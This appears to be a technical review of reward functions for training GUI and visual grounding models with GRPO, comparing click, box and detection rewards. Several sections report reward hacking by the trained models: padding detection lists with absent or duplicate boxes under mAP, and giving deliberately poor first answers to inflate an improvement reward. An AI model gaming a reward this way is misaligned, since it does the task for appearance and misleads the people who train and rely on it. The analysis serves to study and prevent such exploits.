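Tang and colleagues justify the bell-shaped reward with records of human taps, which cluster around the middle of elements. But in live-site tests by Yuan, Yao and colleagues, clicks near the middle worked hardly better than clicks elsewhere in the box.

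Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *FDC-Ground*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use a distance in pixels, with $D$ for the screen's diagonal:

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)e^{-0.004\,d} + 0.5\,h$$

The paper's formula is meant to give the same miss about the same reward on any screen. When the maximum distance increases from 1,000 to 3,000 pixels, the reward for a 300-pixel miss rises from 0.49 to 0.81 under the squared formula, but only from 0.21 to 0.27 under the paper's. This difference probably matters less than it seems, since GRPO only compares rewards for rollouts on the same screenshot and divides by their standard deviation.

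### Two clicks four pixels apart

The cancel button from the earlier examples has the target box [200, 410, 300, 450] on a 1280 by 720 pixel screen. The table shows the reward for four clicks, assuming $C = 1$ for UI-AGILE and a predicted box the same size as the target for GUI-G².

| Click | Hit | SE-GUI | UI-AGILE | GUI-G² | FDC-Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (250, 430), centre | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
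| (298, 430), 2 pixels inside the edge | 1 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| (302, 430), 2 pixels outside | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.78 |
| (88, 64), far corner | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A model that always clicked two pixels past the target's edge would have zero accuracy but would still receive 73% of the maximum reward under GUI-G², 52% under FDC-Ground and 46% under SE-GUI.

GUI-G² can give a miss a higher reward than a hit. A click at (298, 448), just inside the button's lower right corner, earns 1.23, but the miss at (302, 430) earns 1.46. This happens because the lines of equal reward are ellipses, while the button is a rectangle.

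Because GUI-G² has no hit term, it can also give a higher reward for aiming between two buttons than for choosing one. Suppose a second button, "keep subscription", has the box [320, 410, 420, 450], and the model has an even chance of picking the right button. Picking one gives an average reward of 1.27. Placing the predicted box in the middle of the gap between them always misses, but gives a reward of 1.32. The other three formulas all give a higher average reward for picking a button. Tang and colleagues do not report clicks in gaps, so this is a prediction from the formula.

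The coverage term has a related weakness when the prediction is far off. A box of the right size placed 200 pixels too far right gets a coverage of 0.14. Making it four times as wide around the same centre raises that to 0.54, although the click has not moved. For a box that is only slightly off-centre, coverage is highest at a width a few percent above the correct one, so the incentive to predict oversized boxes, as seen under the IoU reward, is mostly a problem for misses. Tang and colleagues tracked the distance to the target but not box size.

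### When a miss gets a positive advantage

GRPO reinforces rollouts that score above their group's average. In a group of eight, four rollouts might click "keep subscription" and four might click the far corner of the screen. Under the hit reward or UI-AGILE's reward, all eight earn 0, so none of the clicks is reinforced. Under the other three rewards, the clicks on "keep subscription" score higher because that button is closer to the target. They get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. The update then makes the model more likely to click a button that does the opposite of what the user asked.

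Reinforcing the nearest miss can be useful. If a model clicks 20 pixels below the right button, it only needs to click higher, and the graded reward favours rollouts that do. But closeness on a screen often has nothing to do with meaning, so the nearest miss may be an accurate click on the wrong element.

A hit in the group does not always prevent this. With FDC-Ground's formula, one hit among eight rollouts could give:

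| Rollouts | Click | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre of the cancel button | 1.50 | +2.34 |
| 4 | centre of "keep subscription" | 0.57 | +0.10 |
| 3 | far corner | 0.15 | −0.91 |

With the hit reward, all seven misses would have had an advantage of −0.38.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that many wrong clicks received positive advantages in this way, and designed FDC-Pruning to filter them out. The method samples answers until one hits or the number of samples reaches a maximum. If the group contains both hits and misses, it keeps only the hits with positive advantages and the misses with negative ones. It then updates the model using the few remaining answers with the largest advantages (four in the main experiments). In the table above, it would discard the four clicks on "keep subscription" and train on the other four rollouts.

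If every rollout misses, however, the filter is off and the program takes the largest advantages. The nearest miss then still has no hit to compete with. Sampling until a rollout hits makes this rarer, but Zeng and colleagues found that even with 32 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter base model never hit the target for 22% of the prompts, and the 3-billion-parameter one for 27%.

They compared five set-ups on ScreenSpot:

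| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hit reward | 74.4 |
| Squared distance reward, as in SE-GUI | 85.5 |
| FDC-Ground's distance reward | 85.9 |
| The same, keeping the largest advantages | 86.7 |
| The same, with FDC-Pruning | 88.1 |

The last two rows both sample 16 rollouts and keep four, so the filter accounts for the 1.4-point difference between them. Changing only the random seed can move scores by nearly as much. Yuan, Yao and colleagues got between 80.0% and 81.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 in three runs with the hit reward. In a separate test on web screenshots, with a smaller model and four rollouts per group, pruning as a whole had a larger effect. It raised the score from 66.1% to 72.0% and cut training time by 15%.

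The 11-point gap between the hit reward and the distance rewards is harder to believe. These runs presumably used the 7-billion-parameter model, since the smaller one only reached 82.1% with the full method. Zeng and colleagues list 84.7% for the larger model before any training, so the hit reward would have lowered its score by ten points. Other groups have trained the same model with the hit reward and improved it.

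### Do graded rewards find more targets?

Direct comparisons of graded and hit rewards disagree. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hit reward with SE-GUI's graded reward and tested on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are small and hits are rare. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points both with unfiltered training data (from 27.1% to 31.3%) and after they filtered out bad examples (from 35.8% to 40.0%). The gain varied by type of software. Accuracy for engineering design software rose from 14.8% to 36.4% on the filtered data, but accuracy for creative and scientific software fell by two to four points in both comparisons.

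It is also unclear which formula produced these gains. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SE-GUI's released code computes $1 - (d/d_{\max})^2$, while the paper gives $(1 - d/d_{\max})^2$. The code's reward changes little near the target. Moving a click from the centre of "keep subscription" to two pixels outside the cancel button raises that reward by 0.007, compared with 0.10 under the published formula.

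Results are mixed for rewards that are graded only inside the box. Lian and colleagues report a 10% improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro. They usually give relative percentages, so this is probably about 3.5 points for their 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 37.9%. *GUI-Spotlight* tested nearly the same idea, a bonus that increases as the click's Chebyshev distance from the centre decreases, and got slightly worse results than with the plain hit reward. Its model crops the screenshot several times before it clicks, so it may have less to gain from better aim.

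A centre bonus also changes which examples the model learns from. If all eight rollouts hit, the hit reward alone gives no training signal. With the bonus, even tiny differences in reward become full-sized advantages, as with the edge reward in GUI-G1. Training then makes about half of these correct clicks less likely. A group of eight misses still gives no signal, so the bonus adds training only on targets the model can already hit. Lian and colleagues handle misses separately by cropping the screenshot and letting the model try again.

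Tang and colleagues make the strongest claim for graded rewards. On ScreenSpot-v2, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% with the Gaussian reward, 87.4% with the hit reward, 85.8% with an IoU reward thresholded at 0.5, and 86.5% with the hit and IoU rewards combined. They also tracked the average distance between the click and the target's centre on ten hard examples during training. With the other rewards, the distance fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels. With the Gaussian reward, it fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels, though a click 150 pixels from the centre would still miss most buttons.

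Their explanation is that the Gaussian reward guides the model toward the target from anywhere on the screen, but the formula only partly supports this. For a button 100 pixels wide, a click 290 pixels to the side earns a point reward of about 0.00000005. The coverage reward fades more slowly and would still be 0.015, so it probably provided most of the guidance at that distance, unless the model improved by learning from other examples.

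Further tests suggest that reward outside the box matters. Setting the Gaussian reward to 0 for every miss lowered accuracy to 88.4%, and using one fixed width for all elements lowered it to 87.8%. Dropping the coverage term gave 92.1%, and dropping the point term gave 90.2%. The smaller differences mean little, because one setting, with $\sigma$ equal to half the element's width and height, appears twice under different names and scored 93.3% and 91.4%.

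### GuirlVG against GUI-G²

Kang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their GuirlVG comparison on ScreenSpot, described earlier, the hit reward did better than the two IoU rewards and a reward for clicks within 80 pixels of the centre.

None of these four is a graded reward for click points. The 80-pixel reward uses distance but is still either 1 or 0, and its cutoff fits the elements badly. For the cancel button, it would accept a click on the nearest ten pixels of "keep subscription". The only comparison of a graded reward with an ungraded one is for boxes, where plain IoU beat thresholded IoU by 1.7 points. The experiment therefore favours the hit reward over these alternatives, but it did not test a Gaussian or graded distance reward.

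The two studies started from the same family of models, Qwen2.5-VL, but differ in most other respects:

| | Kang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 2,000 | about 100,000 |
| Output | point or box, depending on the reward | box |
| Written reasoning | yes | not in the best model |
| Test | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 |
| Before training (%) | 72.6 | 88.8 |
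| Hit reward (%) | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Best graded reward (%) | 81.6 (IoU) | 93.3 (Gaussian) |

The main problem with Tang and colleagues' comparison is that their training run with the hit reward seems to have gone wrong. The rows for accuracy before training and with the hit reward show that the model was slightly worse after training on 100,000 examples, and it ended in the same range as their control runs with random rewards. Kang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to 91.9% on ScreenSpot-v2 with the hit reward and only 5,200 examples.

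They got there partly by tuning the KL penalty. Lowering its coefficient from 0.04 to 0.0001 raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 83.4% to 85.6%, and making the penalty grow with the reward raised it to 87.4%. That improvement is larger than the gap between the best and worst of their four rewards. Tang and colleagues used 0.04 throughout. Against a well-tuned hit reward, the Gaussian reward's advantage shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.4, and the model trained with the Gaussian reward had about twenty times as much training data. Neither study trained both rewards on the same data with the penalty tuned for each.

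Graded rewards seem most useful when the model almost never succeeds at first. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns to mark points and draw lines on images. It used the marking tool 0.23 times per example when only marks close to the right place earned a reward, and 0.64 times when near misses earned partial credit. The comparison does not include accuracy.

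Graded rewards also depend more on correct labels. A distance reward trains the model to click closer to the labelled point, even when that point is wrong. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* trains a model on its own guesses, each a single point that may lie outside the target element. With a yes-or-no reward, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 87.6% to 88.9% during training. With a distance reward, the model learned faster at first, but its accuracy then fell from 87.7% to 85.2%.

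### Strict bonuses behind a gate

Reward designs from 2026 still differ. *GUI-AC* (2026) adopts both Gaussian terms, while Pei and colleagues kept the plain hit reward for clicks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes substantial gains to the Gaussian reward but warns against assuming that any rule-based reward is impossible to game.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-Token*, built a safeguard into a graded reward for boxes in photographs:

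$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{IoU}} + g\,(0.5\,R_{\text{coord}} + 2\,R_{\text{bonus}})$$

The coordinate term scores each of the box's four numbers separately, with partial credit for errors below 5%, 1% and 0.3% of the image's size. The bonus is 0.5 for an IoU of at least 0.5, plus 1 more at 0.9 and 2 more at 0.95. The gate $g$ is 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

Without the gate, a box at exactly the right height but on the wrong side of the picture would earn credit for its two correct coordinates. If no box in the group touched the target, this credit would determine all the advantages, just as distance does for clicks. The gate sets this credit to zero, including in the groups that FDC-Pruning leaves unfiltered. The gate does not affect the bonus, which already requires an IoU of 0.5.

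On RefCOCO, the results for a 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Mean IoU (%) | IoU ≥ 0.5 (%) | IoU ≥ 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.4 | 79.0 | 31.7 |
| Then IoU and format rewards | 76.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Then the full reward without the gate | 80.4 | 91.9 | 31.3 |
| Then the full reward with the gate | 84.3 | 93.1 | 33.4 |

The IoU reward helped the model find the right object but slightly reduced the share of nearly perfect boxes. The full reward with the gate improved both, and the gate added 3.9 points of mean IoU.

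Small objects gained very little at the strictest threshold. Among 375 targets that cover less than 5% of the image, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95 rose from 1.07% to 1.30%, or from about four objects to five. Zhu and colleagues shifted every coordinate of the correct boxes by 0.3% of the image's size, which lowered the IoU by 2.8% for large objects and 6.1% for small ones. After such an error, the box for a typical large object would still earn the top bonus, but the box for a typical small object would lose it. The bonus is worth 4 of the 9 points a perfect box can earn.

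## How rewards over several boxes or several attempts are exploited

The rewards discussed so far compare one point or box with one target. Some tasks require several boxes, and some systems let the model revise its answer. The reward then also needs rules for extra boxes, missed objects and earlier attempts, and a model can sometimes exploit these rules to get a higher reward without finding anything more.

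### Average precision and absent categories

In object detection, where the model boxes every object of the requested kinds, the standard score is average precision. For each category, a program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident and counts a box as correct if its IoU with an unmatched target passes a threshold. After each box, it records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of targets found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over all categories. The version for COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

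Shen and colleagues used mAP as a reward for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each training prompt asked for objects in the image plus one to three descriptions from other images, which the model should have ignored. But the official COCO scoring code skips any category that has no target. This matters little on a whole dataset, where every category occurs somewhere, but a reward scores one image at a time, so false detections of absent categories are not penalized.

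Suppose a photograph shows a dog and two cups, and the prompt asks for dogs, cups, bicycles and umbrellas. A model that boxes the dog and both cups perfectly has an mAP of 1. If it also boxes a bicycle and an umbrella that aren't there, its mAP is still 1. If the photograph did contain a bicycle, missing it would lower the mAP to 0.67. A model that is unsure whether a category is present therefore does best by boxing it every time.

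Duplicates can also go unpenalized for a different reason. The model gives no confidence scores, so Shen and colleagues set them all to 1, and the scoring code keeps the boxes in list order. Once the list has covered every target in a category, further boxes don't change the area under the curve. In an example from the paper, the model repeats the same boxes many times and still gets a fairly high mAP.

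The COCO test did not have this loophole, because Shen and colleagues asked the model for all 80 categories on every image and scored the dataset as a whole. They left out categories with more than ten boxes, since these models tend to miss objects in crowded scenes. They also used OVDEval, a detection test with deliberately confusing absent objects and a version of average precision designed to resist inflation.

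| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.50 |
| Reward: average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| Reward: mAP with a penalty for extra boxes | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |

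Training on mAP lowered the model's mAP from 14.2 to 11.8. Listing everything did not even help it find more objects, since recall fell slightly as well. (The paper's text gives the precision in the last row as 57.6, but its tables consistently have 67.3.)

With the average-precision reward, responses also grew much longer during training, and a KL penalty only slowed the growth. Shen and colleagues normally left that penalty out for detection, so the mAP row in the table probably shows the problem near its worst.

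### What the penalty for extra boxes changes

The successful reward, which Shen and colleagues call odLength, multiplies mAP by a factor that depends on the length of the list:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of target boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

In the example with the dog and two cups, adding the false boxes for a bicycle and an umbrella makes five boxes for three targets, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.6. Listing each correct box four times makes twelve boxes and lowers the reward to 0.25.

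The penalty also changes what an unsure model should do. Suppose it has found the dog and the cups and thinks it may also see a bicycle. Wrongly listing a bicycle lowers the reward by 0.25, and leaving out a real one lowers it by 0.33, so listing it raises the expected reward only if the model is at least 43% sure. For a possible third cup, the threshold is 60%, because missing one of three cups lowers the reward by only about 0.17.

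Shen and colleagues warn that this caution can reduce recall. In their results, recall rose after training at all three model sizes, but less than precision did. For the 32-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0 and recall from 47.6 to 48.7. In example outputs, the model first reasons about which of the requested objects are present and then draws boxes. Shen and colleagues call this an "aha moment" for detection.

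The factor only compares totals, so the model still isn't penalized for a false box if it has missed a real object. If it finds the dog and one cup, it gets 0.75 whether or not it also boxes an umbrella that isn't there.

### How other rewards match boxes to targets

A simpler rule for scoring lists of boxes takes the best IoU that any prediction achieves for each target and averages these values over the targets. Extra boxes never lower this reward, so a model can repeat a box without penalty, or box two objects when it cannot decide between them. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise this rule in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* and use one-to-one matching, in which each prediction can count for at most one target. Their model, PreciseDoc-Reasoner, answers questions about documents and boxes the evidence as it reasons. Its box reward is the share of matched pairs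 with an IoU above 0.5, minus a length penalty. The penalty is the difference between the numbers of predicted and target boxes, divided by the number of predicted boxes.

The one-to-one matching was not enough by itself. Lu and colleagues trained a version without the length penalty, and it produced large numbers of nearly identical boxes:

| Measure | With length penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
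| TRIG, overlap of all predicted with all target regions | 46.42 | 10.50 |
| BBox-DocVQA, boxes | 51.16 | 72.03 |
| BBox-DocVQA, correct answers (%) | 75.97 | 34.57 |

Without the length penalty, the box score on BBox-DocVQA could rise by 21 points while the model gave far fewer correct answers, because that score measures only recall. Anyone who tested only the box score would have concluded that the penalty was a mistake. The drop in correct answers is striking because the answer made up 80% of the total reward and the boxes only 20%. Lu and colleagues report that the responses became extremely long and sometimes ended without an answer.

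*SIFThinker* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tries to prevent inflated average-precision rewards. It averages two values: the IoU between the total areas covered by the predictions and by the targets, and the mean IoU of one-to-one matched pairs. Extra boxes elsewhere in the image lower the first value, but copies of a correct box change neither. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.8 on OVDEval, against 26.3 for Shen and colleagues' method trained on the same data. The two systems also differ in their use of depth information and in how they reason, so the matching rule may account for only part of the gap.

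In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) match predicted boxes to targets one to one and divide the total IoU by the number of predictions or targets, whichever is larger. This penalizes extra boxes and missed targets alike.

Some developers tolerate extra boxes on purpose. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model marks the objects it mentions while it reasons about a question. The annotations cover only some of the useful objects, so penalizing every unmatched object would discourage the model from pointing to good evidence. Unmatched objects therefore don't affect the reward, apart from a cap on their number. If the model marks several objects that match the same annotated one, only the earliest counts, so later attempts don't raise the reward.

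The table compares the rewards for three imperfect answers. It assumes that all boxes are the same size, that boxes on a target fit it exactly, and that correct boxes come first.

| Rule | Five copies on one target | One correct box and one elsewhere | Two of four targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best IoU for each target | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
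| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mehrab and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, boxes | 1 | 0.5, or 1 if marked as a separate object | 0.5 |

Lu and colleagues' reward formula penalizes a missing box more than an extra one. With four targets, three correct boxes score 0.67, while four correct boxes and a false one score 0.8. When a model is unsure how many boxes to draw, drawing slightly too many should therefore score better than drawing too few.

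Zhang and colleagues found that their box reward raised average accuracy on all six of their counting and spatial reasoning tests, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. They also trained a version to mark objects with points, using a reward that counts surplus points on an object as errors. This reward brought no consistent gain, which they attribute to its coarser feedback. They do not report how many unmatched objects the models marked, and reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether longer training would fill the responses with irrelevant boxes up to the cap.

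### Rewarding the answer that there is no target

A model trained only on images that contain the target is never rewarded for declining to draw a box. If it is asked for a "person with blue shirt" in a photograph of someone in a red shirt, it may box that person anyway. In *GenSeg-R1*, Hegde, Chacko and colleagues (2026) trained a model to return a "no target" flag in such cases. When nothing matches, the model gets a reward of 10 for the flag and a penalty if it draws a box instead.

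GenSeg-R1-G was trained with this reward, and GenSeg-R1-4B was trained without it. The test used 642 phrases with a target and 358 without.

| Model | Correct "no target" answers (%) | Existing targets wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| GenSeg-R1-G | 82.40 | 3 of 642 |
| GenSeg-R1-4B | 79.05 | 12 of 642 |
| Seg-R1-7B | 0 | 0 of 642 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | 0 | 0 of 642 |

The last two models are earlier systems that always draw something. The no-target reward can't explain the large gap between them and the GenSeg models, because GenSeg-R1-4B did nearly as well without it. The reward added at most 12 correct refusals, and some of those may be due to GenSeg-R1-G's different training data or its additional reward for the quality of the final object outline.

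Hegde and colleagues think the format reward taught GenSeg-R1-4B to use the flag. But its base model, Qwen3-VL, is newer than the Qwen2.5-VL used in the two earlier systems and may already have been better at detecting when nothing matched. Hegde and colleagues don't report the base model's refusal rate, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

The large reward did not make the model refuse too often. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same example, so a model can't earn the reward for refusing when the image contains the target.

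### Rewards for improving on a first answer

Some systems have the model write a first box, criticise it and then write a final one. A reward for the gain in IoU from the first box to the final one should encourage useful corrections, but a model can also increase the gain by making its first box worse.

Mehrab and colleagues observed this in a 4-billion-parameter model that finds parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The model boxes the whole object, then the part, and then reviews its answer. In one version, the improvement reward was the gain from the first answer to the final one. The first answer's IoU rose for a while and then collapsed toward zero.

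Chen and colleagues use a reward of this kind in SIFThinker:

$$R = \text{IoU}_{\text{final}} + (\text{IoU}_{\text{final}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{first}})$$

Mehrab and colleagues reward the first and final answers separately, each with twice the IoU, and calculate the gain from these doubled values. In place of plain IoU, they use their combined measure for several boxes. They also run SAM 3, a separate segmentation model, on every training example beforehand. The final answer earns an improvement reward only to the extent that it beats both the model's first answer and SAM 3's.

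The next table applies these formulas to two trajectories with the same final box. One starts with a good box and the other with a terrible one. SAM 3's IoU is 0.60.

| Reward | First 0.70, final 0.75 | First 0.05, final 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Final IoU plus gain (SIFThinker) | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| First, final and gain, doubled | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The same, with the SAM 3 baseline | 3.0 | 1.9 |

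Under SIFThinker's formula, the bad start adds so much to the reward that the second trajectory would still score higher, at 0.95, even if its final IoU were only 0.50.

The third row is a tie because the first answer's IoU cancels out. If $a$ is the first IoU and $b$ the final one, the reward is $2a + 2b + (2b - 2a) = 4b$. Rewarding the first answer separately removes the incentive to make it worse but adds no incentive to make it good. The baseline, SAM 3's IoU $c$, adds that incentive when $a$ is below $c$ and $b$ is above it, because the reward is then $2a + 4b - 2c$, which rises with $a$. Once the first answer is better than SAM 3's, its IoU cancels out again. If SAM 3 finds nothing, $c$ is 0 and the baseline adds no incentive on that example.

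This makes the collapse harder to explain than the paper suggests. Mehrab and colleagues write that the model learned to give deliberately poor first answers to inflate the gain. If the failed version lacked only the baseline, the IoU terms gave the model no incentive to do so, and its first answers may have drifted, as box sizes may have in GUI-G1, because nothing constrained them. But they describe the experiment as a check on both the first-answer reward and the baseline. If they removed both, the model did have an incentive to start badly. With both in place, the quality of the first answer stayed stable.

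The reward also penalizes other ways of faking a correction. The model loses a point if its output reports an adjustment but the box stays the same, or reports none but the box changes. A final box that is worse than the first one lowers its reward as well.

The review step and its rewards brought a modest gain. On the InstructPart test, the full system had a mean IoU of 75.56, compared with 73.98 for a version trained without them. The fully trained model still scored 75.40 when it gave a single answer with no review, so nearly all of the benefit came from training with the review step rather than from the corrections themselves. As training went on, the first answers got better and the model stopped changing them.

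Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate SIFThinker's first boxes were. Removing the entire box reward lowered the average score on a set of visual questions from 0.760 to 0.695, so the reward was useful overall, but they did not test the improvement term separately. Reinforcement learning used only 200 examples, which may have left little time for the first boxes to deteriorate. Before that, the model was trained on supervised examples that started with boxes much larger than the target and then narrowed them, so a poor first box was part of the intended behaviour.

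SIFThinker also rewards improvement in the model's answers over the course of training. It adds to each rollout's reward the difference between that rollout's answer score and the group's average score at the previous training step. Subtracting this average doesn't affect the advantages, because it is the same for every rollout in the group, so the added term only doubles the weight of the answer score.

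### Self-correction that depends on knowing the answer

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether a model can correct its own boxes. A program draws the model's predicted box in red on the photograph and shows it to the model again with an instruction to fix any errors. The model gets two rounds of correction, so it produces three boxes.

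The starting model was Qwen3-VL-4B, which gets 79.6% of the test images right on the first attempt at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. It was trained first with supervised fine-tuning, on examples in which a box moves step by step from an initial error to the target, with explanations written by a larger model, and then with GRPO. The training set had 2,400 examples and the test set 505, in equal parts from RefCOCOg and two harder collections.

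Tripathy and Krishnan also saw bad first answers in an early version, where the training examples started from randomly shifted copies of the correct box. During GRPO, the model learned to start with similarly poor boxes. The problem went away when they replaced the shifted boxes with the untrained model's own mistakes, though they give no figures for this.

An early reward with 15 adjustable settings and six parts, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, also failed. Training was unstable because rewards varied widely and some parts partly cancelled out. The improvement and convergence parts may have conflicted, since the first favours changing the box and the second favours leaving it alone. Training became stable once the reward was replaced with the IoU of the last box plus a small bonus for readable boxes. The number of parts can't fully explain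 the instability, because Mehrab and colleagues combined even more parts without reporting such trouble.

The results depend almost entirely on which of the three boxes counts as the answer:

| Box that counts as the answer | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned, then GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| First one that barely moved from the one before | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one the model is most confident is correct | 72.3 | 76.2 |
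| The one closest to the target | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The self-correction score in the last row is 2.4 points above the base model's, but it was computed by choosing the box closest to the correct answer, which no user has. Such a score can't be lower than the first box's score, even if the later boxes are random guesses, so it doesn't establish that self-correction helps. Every rule for choosing a box without the correct answer did worse than keeping the first box. Tripathy and Krishnan reported the 82.0% as a success in an earlier version of the paper.

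The flaw was in the evaluation, not in the training reward, which scored the last box, the one a user would normally receive. GRPO raised the accuracy of that box by almost ten points, mainly by teaching the model to change its answer less. Using the closest of the three boxes as a training reward would have the same weakness as the best-IoU rule for lists, because a model unsure between two people could earn the full reward by boxing one and then the other.

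Without any training, the loop's last box was correct in only 17.0% of cases, and choosing the closest of the three gave 48.7%. The second figure is surprisingly low, because the closest of three boxes should be at least as good as the first, and the base model normally gets 79.6%. Perhaps the prompt for the iterative version had already made the first answers worse.

The gains from choosing the closest box came mostly from the hardest fifth of the images, where the mean IoU rose from 0.10 to 0.20, but most of those boxes were still wrong. On the easiest two thirds of the images, a later box was worse than the first in 63% of cases after fine-tuning and in 8% after GRPO.

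Tripathy and Krishnan then looked for a signal that could tell the model when to stop. They asked it whether each red box was correct, but its confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the actual IoU. The model also barely used the position of the red box. When they replaced its box on the photograph with the correct one, the IoU of the next prediction rose by just 0.01, from 0.63 to 0.64 for the fine-tuned model and from 0.67 to 0.68 after GRPO. When they drew a box in the mirrored position, the model did not follow it, but its IoU still fell to 0.55 and 0.61, respectively.

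The study covers one small model, with two corrections per image and a short training run. A separately trained model might judge the boxes better. The red outline also adds no visual detail to the photograph. A crop does add detail, but when Mehrab and colleagues showed their model an enlarged view of its first answer before the review, scores rose on three of their four tests and fell on the other, all by less than a point.

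## Why the training update can neglect hard examples

A training set for grounding contains large buttons that the model almost always hits and tiny icons that it almost always misses. GRPO computes advantages by comparing only rollouts for the same example, but every example updates the same network. How much an example contributes to the update depends partly on how often the model succeeds at it.

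### The weight of one example

Suppose the model hits the target with probability $p$. Under the hit reward, the rewards in a large group have a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the resulting advantages:

$$A_{\text{hit}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{miss}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

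The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. At a hit rate of $p = 0.05$, a hit gets +4.36 and a miss gets −0.23, while at $p = 0.95$, a hit gets +0.23 and a miss gets −4.36.

But the rare outcome also occurs in fewer of the group's rollouts. Hits make up a share $p$ of the rollouts, so together they contribute $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The misses contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. The example's total weight is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight would be proportional to $p(1-p)$.

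Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved an exact version for small groups. With $k$ hits among $G$ rollouts, the first update from a group is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the contrast between its hits and its misses. (The contrast is the average parameter change that would make the hits more likely, minus the average change that would make the misses more likely.) For eight rollouts, this gives:

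| Hits among eight | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss | Weight | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group with one hit has the same weight as a group with seven, so the formula itself does not favor easy examples. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of both groups from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split group.

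### What "difficulty bias" means

The idea that GRPO has a difficulty bias comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a study of language models trained on maths problems. They point out that dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, and they removed this step in their own version, Dr. GRPO.

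*DisCO* (2025) and *MCPO* (2026) describe the opposite bias, in which training focuses on questions of medium difficulty and neglects the easiest and hardest ones. The two descriptions are compatible because they compare GRPO with different baselines. Liu and colleagues use training that maximises the plain average success rate, whereas *DisCO* uses equal weight for every question.

According to Bay and Yearick's analysis, GRPO with large groups in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on an example. Under this objective, an increase from 5% to 6% counts more than twice as much as an increase from 50% to 51%. But the same change to the model usually moves a success rate near 5% much less than one near 50%, so the harder example still produces the smaller update.

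Removing the division is therefore a poor way to help hard examples. It shrinks the absolute differences between the weights but increases the relative ones. In the table, an even split goes from 1.5 to 2.3 times the weight of a one-hit group. *DisCO* suggests that removing the division makes the weights less unequal, which is true only of the absolute differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends removing it when the easiest prompts seem to dominate, but this reduces the weight of the easiest and hardest prompts by the same factor.

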